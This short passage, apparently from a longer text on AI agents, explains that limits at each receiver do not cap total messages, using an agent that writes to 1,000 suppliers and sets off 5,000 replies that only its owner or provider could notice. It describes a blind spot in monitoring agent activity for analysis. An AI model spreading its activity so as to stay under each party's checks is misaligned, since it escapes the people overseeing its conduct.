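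Limits at each receiver also don't cap the total number of messages. An agent that writes to 1,000 suppliers and gets 5 replies from each has set off 5,000 replies, although no supplier has seen anything unusual. Only the agent's owner, or a company that provides its accounts or model calls, could notice the total.
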